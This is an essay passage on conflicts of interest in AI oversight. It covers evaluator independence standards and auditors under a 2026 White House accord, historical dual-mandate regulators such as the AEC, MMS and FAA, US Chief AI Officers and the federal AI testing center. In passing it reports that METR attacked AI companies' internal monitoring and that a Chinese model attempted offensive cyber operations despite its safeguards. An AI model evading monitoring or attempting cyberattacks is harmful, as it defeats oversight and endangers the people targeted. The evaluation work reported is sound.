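2. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them air their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and the terms they worked under, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a few specific purposes, such as security and privacy.
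4. Companies shouldn't be able to retaliate, and evaluators should have funding that will continue even if their conclusions are unflattering.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

The first condition allows flat fees, which can still reward approval if a favorable report makes renewal more likely. The fourth condition addresses that problem in principle and is probably the most important of the five. It's also the hardest for a company to meet alone, because the evaluator has to believe that funding will continue after a damning report.

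Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of the third and fifth conditions. That may well have been the right choice, because a limited pilot could lead to a better one, and Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027. But it shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the alternative is no access.

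The forum's detailed rules are in AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that includes a checklist. It bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator financially or organizationally, and it requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest, including equity stakes held by the company's competitors. METR used the standard in a May 2026 report on frontier AI risks.

Bak-Coleman (2026) sharply criticized the forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, which maps the links between the forum's members, AI companies, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk. According to the paper, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that checked on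 oil companies.

Links between evaluators, their funders and AI companies are easy to find. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also signed the forum's letter as co-founder of AIUC, a company with its own certification for AI agents.

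It's less clear how the links affect evaluations. A donor with shares in Anthropic would profit if METR was lenient with Anthropic and strict with OpenAI, while a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone might want METR to be strict with both. Bak-Coleman focuses on the first possibility, but the second could matter more, because an evaluator whose supporters worry about runaway AI has a reason to look for runaway AI and perhaps to neglect more ordinary problems. In 2026 METR spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at each company and found new vulnerabilities at both, which isn't what one would expect from an evaluator that protects Anthropic.

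Bak-Coleman's evidence is about motive and opportunity, and Carpenter and Moss would say that isn't enough to prove capture. Bak-Coleman would reply that public trust matters too, and that the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning everything about the conflicts of METR's staff. An assessment could fail that test even if all its findings were correct.

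People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This produced a second post, in December, about the loopholes in AEF-1. Some of them look like plain oversights:

- The checklist asks whether staff currently work for the company under review or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are hoping to join. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No." Medical and scientific journals usually ask about the past few years.
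- The ban on financial control covers the company under review but not its competitors. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI, and the evaluator would only have to disclose the stake.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them.

The forum could fix most of this by adding a few questions to the checklist. METR's report disclosed the job talks, but readers shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator volunteering more than the standard requires. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

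Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is more serious because disclosure can't fix it. Every embedded evaluator hopes the company will invite it back, so disclosing this in each report wouldn't help readers decide which reports to trust. That hope will stop influencing evaluators only if the company can't decide who comes back.

### Auditors that companies hire

So far, outside evaluators have mostly been nonprofits that take no fees, but ordinary paid auditors are about to join them. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include having outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says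 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also fails to settle who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or agree on a scope that avoids the biggest risks and then advertise the favorable report. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the article's proposals for minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation.

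Even so, OpenAI's response to the accord suggests that the gap is real. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as meeting its commitments. So a six-week pilot by an unpaid nonprofit and a large contract with an accounting firm might both satisfy the accord, although their funding ties are completely different and they would probably examine different things.

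An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These developers can't respond to a bad audit by giving up audits, but they could still change auditors if they choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in financial auditing.

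Yearly audits also give an auditor more reason to keep the developer satisfied, because losing it as a client means losing many future fees. Banning the auditor from owning the developer's shares wouldn't remove that incentive.

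## Agencies told to promote and police the same industry

An auditor who fears losing a client has a stake in writing a favorable report. An overseer can have a similar stake even if nobody pays it, either because it has a dual mandate to promote and police an industry or because it has operational ownership, meaning it runs what it judges. In both cases, the overseer's own gain from approving, t in the approval rule, comes from reputations and careers instead of fees.

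Suppose an agency has 90 people who help companies build a new kind of power plant and 10 who check that the plants are safe. The agency's leaders take credit when the industry grows, and most promotions go to people who helped it grow, partly because growth is easier to measure than safety. A safety engineer finds a flaw in a design the agency has already licensed 20 times. The finding is bad for the companies and also implies that the agency made 20 mistakes, and the engineer has to report it to the person who signed the licenses.

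Promoters have good reason to care about safety, because one terrible accident could destroy the industry. They have much less reason to publicize doubts, which scare off investors whether or not an accident happens. So a dual mandate may affect how hard an agency looks for problems, and what it tells the public, more than it affects how strictly the agency handles known problems.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

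The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power in the United States and keeping it safe. The AEC also made the country's nuclear weapons. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the agency devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. It subsidized research for utilities that built reactors, and it wanted safety rules that wouldn't discourage private investment. It also owned reactors, and its director of regulation could only advise on their safety. Walker worked for the AEC's successor, which might have benefited from an unflattering history of the AEC, but he says it gave him complete independence.

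A reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. Engineers had relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in the radioactive material. But reactors were getting much bigger, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break out of the building. Safety then depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water, and nobody had tested these under realistic accident conditions. The AEC was building a reactor in Idaho to test them, but the project was years behind schedule.

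Some of the delay had little to do with promotion. The contractor managed the project badly, the AEC changed the design partway through, and the Vietnam War squeezed the federal budget. But the AEC's commissioners and their allies in Congress also badly wanted the breeder, a future reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. One official, Milton Shaw, was in charge of both developing the breeder and safety research on existing reactors. When money got tight, Shaw moved some of it from safety research on existing reactors to safety research on breeders. Spending on safety research for existing reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Shaw's division also ignored a request from the AEC's regulatory staff for a study of designs that could withstand a meltdown if the emergency cooling failed.

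The AEC's own licenses made it harder for the agency to ask for research money. The Bureau of the Budget asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was licensing so many reactors it had judged safe. The AEC replied that it had only allowed companies to start building, and that many safety questions remained. This answer was reasonable but awkward for an agency that was also promoting nuclear power.

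In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests using an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out of the break in the system without reaching the core. Meanwhile, Oak Ridge National Laboratory was testing the metal tubes that hold the fuel, which can shatter if they become brittle. Manufacturers claimed the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F, but Oak Ridge found that they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

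In March 1971 the AEC's director of regulation, Harold Price, told a task force under the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer to look into emergency cooling. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting the Idaho project would lose their jobs within months unless the project got more money. The Idaho staff had also taken the test equipment apart to build a better version, and had no money to put it back together. Hanauer asked where else they were in trouble without knowing it.

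The AEC kept the results from the public, and even from Congress until two legislators heard about them on a visit to Idaho. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC wanted to avoid a public debate that could slow the boom in reactor orders. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on May 26. On June 19, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, including a 2,300°F limit for the fuel tubes. Some members of the group distrusted the computer programs used to predict how the cooling would perform, and researchers at Oak Ridge worried that the tubes could still become brittle below the limit. But hearings in Congress were three days away, utilities were short of power, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political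 reasons.

The AEC did place some limits on reactors. Its criteria assumed that a quarter to a third of the emergency water would be lost, and it expected them to force some plants to cut their power by 2 to 8 percent. Shaw complained that the criteria were too strict, although the manufacturers didn't find them unreasonable. The small tests were also a poor model of a power reactor. The test equipment had only one loop for the water to flow through, while commercial plants had two to four, so water was more likely to miss the core in the tests. An appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). Walker says the open questions about emergency cooling eventually proved resolvable.

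The AEC may well have been right that the reactors were safe enough. Its dual mandate seems to have damaged its research and openness more than its technical standards. That was still a serious failing, because in 1971 the AEC didn't know whether the reactors were safe enough.

The secrecy also backfired. In December 1971 a licensing board said it didn't have enough information to license a reactor at Indian Point, near New York City. The AEC then held public hearings on emergency cooling, which took 135 days spread over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an undated online history. The final rule made only small changes to the interim criteria, but the hearings brought many hostile headlines.

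In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) into a regulator and an energy research agency, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) describes the split as a response to "growing criticism" of a "basic conflict" between regulation and promotion. The energy shortage of 1973 was also important, because Nixon wanted a single agency to pursue energy self-sufficiency and the AEC's laboratories were an obvious place to start. Congress might have been slower to break up the AEC if safety had been the only reason.

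### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC for Congress. Both chambers sent it every bill on atomic energy and usually accepted its recommendations. By the early 1960s it also authorized the AEC's entire budget. Because the AEC answered to only this committee, it could not play one congressional committee against another, as agencies often can.

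Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its power mostly to demand more reactors, sooner. In 1956, one of its members, Representative Chet Holifield, joined Senator Albert Gore in proposing that the government build six nuclear plants of different designs. The House narrowly rejected the proposal. Holifield, nicknamed "Mr. Atomic Energy," later became one of the committee's two alternating chairmen and accused nuclear power's critics of "scare tactics." In early 1971, while the Atomic Energy Commission was worrying about its cooling tests, the committee was complaining that reactor licensing took too long.

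Nobody paid the committee to take this position, but its members' influence came from the importance of atomic energy and would have declined if the industry had shrunk. When critics complained in the late 1960s that the committee wasn't overseeing the AEC carefully, the two became even closer because they had a shared record to defend.

It's hard to tell how much serving on the committee changed anyone's mind, because legislators who already liked nuclear power had more reason to seek a seat and to stay. Holifield stayed for 28 years. Either way, giving one committee so much control was risky because it left skeptics in Congress with few ways to challenge the AEC.

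### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties on the oil and gas they produced, and inspected their rigs. More drilling meant more leases and royalties, which brought the government billions of dollars, while a successful inspection program produced no visible results.

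On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The presidential commission that investigated the spill wrote that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). The commission's co-chairman, former senator Bob Graham, said the conflict led to "revenue trumping safety," according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

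About six years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a consultant reported that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, but the Minerals Management Service (MMS) required no changes, according to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010). The article also reports that the agency suppressed warnings from its own scientists that drilling in the Arctic Ocean could harm fish, polar bears and whales.

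The Arctic example is better evidence of a lean toward drilling, because the agency had to act to hide the warnings. An agency can ignore a consultant's report for many reasons, including a lack of engineers who understand it. The device on the Deepwater Horizon well failed, but that doesn't show why the MMS didn't change the rules.

The article also says that MMS employees routinely accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from the companies they regulated. This was ordinary corruption. Friendly relations with the industry may have made it easier, but splitting the agency's missions wouldn't necessarily stop inspectors from accepting gifts.

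The MMS was also short of resources. The commission found that the agency's funding stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. Even an agency with only one mission would have struggled to keep up. But politicians who see an agency mainly as a source of revenue may be slow to pay for more inspectors.

About a month after the explosion, before the commission had released its findings, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" among separate bodies. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) interprets the decision as a sign that the government blamed combining these missions for the spill. It may have, but breaking up an unpopular agency is also a quick way for the government to show that it is acting.

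### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

In 1958 Congress created the agency that became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and made it responsible for both ensuring air safety and fostering air commerce. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of going easy on the fast-growing discount airline. Later that year Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce and made safety its highest priority. The change was partial, because the law still directs the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

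The FAA also lets manufacturers do much of the certification of their own aircraft, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. Boeing employees called authorized representatives did some of this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Their position was much like that of Gujarat's pollution auditors, except that they depended on the company for their whole livelihood.

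Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

A House committee found several cases of authorized representatives failing to pass information to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, for example, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't relay them to the agency, and Boeing's design changes were inadequate. Boeing also knew one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this, and the rules didn't require it to.

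The FAA lacked information in these cases, so they reveal little about how it would have used that information. Its judgment after the first crash looks worse. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had already sent pilots emergency instructions, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, until the second crash three months after the estimate.

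Majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work.

Congress removed most of the FAA's duty to promote aviation 22 years before the first crash of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people often cite as an example of what goes wrong when a regulator promotes its industry. The agency may have kept promoting the industry out of habit, but delegation seems more likely to have been the bigger problem, since the FAA depended on Boeing employees to tell it what was wrong with Boeing's plane. An agency that had never promoted its industry could become just as dependent if it had too few engineers.

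### What failures can and can't show

These agencies are famous examples of dual mandates because something went wrong. We can study them to learn how a dual mandate can affect an agency's decisions, but not how often it does. Suppose 40 agencies both promote and police an industry, another 40 only police one, and four in each group have a major failure over 30 years. Someone who studied only the four dual-mandate agencies that failed would find a conflict of interest every time, even though the failure rate was 10 percent in both groups.

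The MMS had the same three missions for 28 years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Its structure may have made a disaster more likely, but something else, such as the move into deeper water, has to explain why the explosion happened in 2010.

The AEC is the most convincing of the three cases, even though tests, not an accident, started the controversy over emergency cooling. Walker could read the agency's internal records, which provide direct evidence that officials worried about how the test results would affect licenses and public opinion. For the MMS and the FAA, much of the argument relies on investigators' conclusions after a disaster, when people were looking for someone to blame.

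The political scientist Christopher Carrigan tried to avoid the selection problem by studying a broad set of U.S. federal agencies. His study, *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), began as a dissertation and became a book in 2017. He compared how well agencies met their goals depending on whether they regulated, did other work, or did both. He measured performance with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that the White House budget office used in the 2000s to grade federal programs, and used a survey of federal employees to measure how clear each agency's goals were.

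Carrigan found that regulators with several purposes performed worse, and that unclear and conflicting goals affected how they behaved. But he argues that separating the purposes can sometimes be even worse, because the work may require a lot of coordination. The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and also supervises banks, faces this tradeoff. Congress let it keep both jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. Its defenders had told Congress that supervising banks gave it information it needed for monetary policy, while critics had replied that it might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes as a supervisor.

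Carrigan also disputes the usual account of the MMS, arguing that people who blame the agency's conflicting missions overlook how it was organized and what politicians wanted from it. The royalty collectors had their own associate director and worked mainly in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf. It isn't obvious why an inspector in Louisiana would go easy on a rig to help an office in Colorado meet its revenue targets.

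This is a good objection to the claim that royalties corrupted safety, but it doesn't fully rule out a problem with the agency's structure. Leasing and inspection were in the same offshore division, so the same managers were responsible for opening up the seabed and policing activity there. Carrigan's budget analysis also accounts for Congress's decision to let the MMS use rents from offshore leases to offset some of its costs. This ordinary funding tie would have given the agency a reason to want more leases even if its missions had been perfectly compatible.

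Carrigan's explanation gives politics a much larger role. After examining congressional hearings, budgets, new laws and opinion polls from the early 1980s to about 2010, he argues that political and public pressure helped push the agency toward oil production. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, similarly argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up the permits for BP's well. If these arguments are right, splitting the agency earlier might not have helped much, because a separate safety agency would have answered to the same Congress.

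But the political and structural explanations are compatible. Politicians who want more drilling have a reason to put leasing and safety under the same management, and in Carrigan's own mathematical model, combining missions is a political choice. A dual mandate can then keep favoring the industry after those politicians have left office.

Carrigan's comparison of agencies also has limits. Agencies didn't receive their dual mandates at random, so those with several purposes may just have harder jobs. The White House scores measured whether programs achieved their goals, not whether they were too lenient. A licensing office whose main goal was to process permits on time could have earned a high score by approving every application.

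## Government bodies that both promote and review AI

Since 2024 every U.S. federal agency has had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who must both get staff to use more artificial intelligence and stop uses that are too dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of duties on a much larger scale, but it mostly licensed other people's reactors. A Chief AI Officer reviews systems that colleagues want to use, and sometimes ones the officer bought.

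### Chief AI Officers

Federal agencies' chief AI officers have been expected to advocate AI from the start, although the White House only began calling them "AI advocates" in 2025. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-24-10, gave agencies 60 days to appoint these officers. It assigned them 21 duties: ten for coordinating the agency's use of AI, four for promoting innovation and seven for managing risks. The innovation duties included advocating the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public, and the risk duties included waiving the memo's safeguards for particular systems.

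In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Promoting AI adoption now comes first among the duties of chief AI officers, whom agencies appoint to "champion their agency's AI goals." The officers still have to oversee "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An agency has to stop using such a system if it can't properly reduce the risks. Neither memo covers AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own test office for weapons.

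Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* treats the 2025 policy as largely a continuation of the previous one. That seems right about the chief AI officer's conflicting duties to promote and review AI, which appear in both memos, but the balance has shifted toward promotion. At smaller agencies, the officer can now be one civil service grade more junior, which may make it harder to say no to a department head. The White House also wants each agency to measure the maturity of its AI adoption. This will probably pull effort toward adoption and away from oversight, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of divided attention predicts.

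In the White House (2025) announcement of the new policy, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed the slow adoption of AI on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

Most Chief AI Officers have another job. For *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) looked for the officers of 266 agencies in October 2024 and found 80 whom agencies had publicly named. Of those, 89 percent already held another significant title. 29 percent were chief information officers and 15 percent were chief data officers, though some of the other titles were outside technology. Only one agency had hired its officer from outside government.

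A chief information officer typically buys and runs an agency's computer systems. Suppose one who is also the agency's Chief AI Officer buys a chatbot that answers questions about disability benefits, and it gives some people the wrong answer. She already has to both promote and review AI, and now she also has to find fault with a system she bought and runs. Wang and colleagues raise the simpler concern that officers with two jobs may not be able to give AI oversight enough priority.

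The officers also have little help. About two-thirds of agencies didn't specifically request AI money from Congress in their 2025 budgets. The rest, excluding the Department of Defense, requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations, enough to pay perhaps two people.

### Waivers, pilots and labels

An officer who wants a high-impact system to go ahead can waive some of its safeguards. According to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), M-25-21 allows this if compliance would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. Langevin considers this test more permissive than the one in M-24-10, although the older memo also let officers waive safeguards that would seriously obstruct critical operations.

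The officer can instead approve a pilot project, which is exempt from the full requirements if it is limited in scale and duration. Before this, the officer sets up the process for deciding which systems count as high-impact.

Agencies have to report their waivers to OMB, but there doesn't seem to be a public total. Langevin looked at four of the compliance plans that agencies published under the new memo, mostly in September and October 2025:

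| Agency | Waivers | How it handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Not disclosed | The Chief AI Officer decides with other officials, based on a written risk assessment, and reviews each waiver yearly |
| General Services Administration | Not disclosed | Requests go to the Chief AI Officer and to a board that the officer co-chairs |
| Department of Labor | Expects none | No set process apart from its form for assessing each system's impact |
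| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | Expects none | Still writing its policy |

The General Services Administration (GSA) has a particular interest in AI because it buys technology for the rest of the government. In August 2025 it launched USAi.gov, a platform to help other agencies adopt general-purpose AI. Its Chief AI Officer therefore handles waivers at an agency with an AI product to promote. GSA also has a safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. That review should help, but the team works for the same agency.

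Even a full count of waivers would be of little use by itself. Suppose two agencies each have ten systems that really are high-impact. The first agency's officer labels all ten as high-impact and waives a test for three. The second agency's officer labels only four as high-impact and waives nothing, so the agency reports no waivers even though six of its high-impact systems are running without any of the required safeguards. It would be more useful to compare how many systems similar agencies label high-impact, and then have someone else check a sample of the labels.

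One rule in M-25-21 reduces the conflict between promoting AI and reviewing it. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, someone who had no part in developing it must review it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Langevin writes that M-24-10 gave the independent review to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, so the newer rule makes it easier to use a reviewer who isn't also the agency's AI advocate. The signature should help too, because officials are more careful when they expect blame for a bad approval. But the reviewer can still be a colleague of the developers who depends on the same boss for promotion.

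The conflict may be worst where AI saves an agency money. Medicare's WISeR experiment is meant to test whether AI can speed up prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Langevin worries that the system could wrongly delay or deny care. A reviewer inside Medicare would be judging a tool that might reduce Medicare's spending, much as Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that brought in penalties.

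The evidence so far shows that officers who both promote and review AI have an opportunity to favor promotion, but nobody seems to have shown that their promotional duties changed the result of a review. Limited resources and a general failure to carry out AI duties could also explain much of the weak oversight. Of the 42 agencies whose 2024 plans Wang and colleagues read, 25 reported developing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and only nine explained how these would work. That gap could reflect a preference for promotion, but agencies also said they were short of money, expertise and technical infrastructure. Langevin cites earlier research that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under the main federal AI rules. If agencies are neglecting most of their AI duties, weak review isn't necessarily a sign that they favor promotion.

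### The American testing center

Chief AI Officers oversee the AI that the government uses. A small center in the Commerce Department tests the most powerful models that companies sell to the public. The center has had three names in about three years.

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, as it was originally called, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Politicians soon also wanted it to help in the competition with China. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role in tracking China's progress in AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

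The next month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to guard against foreign regulations that burden American technology. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence."

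Dropping the word "safety" suggests a change in the administration's priorities, but it doesn't show that the tests changed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two people familiar with the center, reports that it was still testing models in mid-2026 as it had under Biden.

The center earns no fee for a favorable result and has no power to approve or block a model. Neither AI companies nor other parts of the government have to follow its advice. The center depends on the companies for access and on politicians for money and leadership, and it belongs to a department whose main mission is economic growth.

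Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The center also received a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, half of which brings its funding for the year to about $15 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a July hearing that the center could use more resources.

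OpenAI has also asked for more money for the center, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The request suggests that OpenAI probably isn't very worried about the center's tests, though it might also have good reasons to want competent testers, such as learning about flaws before its customers do.

Kratsios told Congress that the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector, and that he wants them to come for "tours of duty." This would probably be a good way to get expertise, but many of the testers would expect to work for an AI company afterwards, perhaps one whose model they had just tested.

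### Two lost directors and a halt in publishing

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. According to Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called Fall's departure a resignation but also cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since Fall left.

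In De Chiara and Schwarz's theory, firms influence future regulators through the people they visibly hire. The White House can also influence them by firing officials publicly. Even if Burns's removal had nothing to do with a test result, the next permanent director will know that the job can end within a week.

The center also now says little publicly. In June the administration told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. There are decent security reasons for this, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities might help hackers. But if the center finds that a model is dangerous, customers now can't read about it, and if it is too lenient with a company, outside experts can't catch the mistake.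 Government crash testers, by contrast, publish their data on cars.

Outsiders also know little about the rules for the tests. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework, in which the center has a role, for testing advanced models before release. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about it and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

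The halt was partial. In July the center and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The finding was clearly adverse, but it concerned a foreign competitor, so it doesn't show whether the center would be as frank about an American model.

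The closest thing to a documented change in what an evaluation covers also involves Chinese models. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. According to reports that Khanna cites, the center's latest evaluations left out information on this kind of manipulation. If the center were simply promoting American AI, one would expect it to include this information, because evidence of Chinese propaganda helps American companies market their own models. Officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, or the testers may have run out of time. It's unclear from the reports whether the center stopped running these tests or only stopped publishing the results.

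The government does not always favor its AI industry. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

But the center's tests seem to have had little influence on these decisions. It apparently tested Anthropic's technology days before the shutdown, while presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over what to do. (Transformer, which describes this struggle, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI evaluation work, so the publication may have reasons to want a stronger center.) The shutdown is therefore evidence about the White House more than about the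 center. A government can also be harsh with a company it dislikes and lenient with the rest, and this one has discussed owning part of OpenAI.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

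The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI."

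Critics fear that the center might now alter or mute its findings to please the tech industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The new arrangement creates an opportunity for interference, but nobody has pointed to a test result that changed because of it.

Informal reporting makes interference harder to detect. If a department head orders testers in writing to drop a finding, Congress can ask for the order, but a phone call from someone at the White House suggesting that a finding is overblown may leave no record. It is also unclear whether White House officials would want more alarming findings or fewer. Kratsios speaks for an administration that wants American companies to win, but Cairncross is responsible for protecting the country from cyberattacks and might want more.

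### Britain and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar potential conflict of interest. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment and expand the use of AI in public services. The British government signed a partnership with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July, and the institute tests both companies' models. A damning report on either company's models could embarrass a partner that the department hopes will create jobs in Britain.

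Even so, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the American center, according to Transformer. Testers in a department that promotes AI can therefore still look for problems and tell companies about them.

Finding vulnerabilities is a fairly easy test of independence, though, because companies usually want to fix them before a launch. The institute would show more independence by publicly advising against the release of a model that a partner of the British government was keen to sell. The companies also chose what to include in their own documents.

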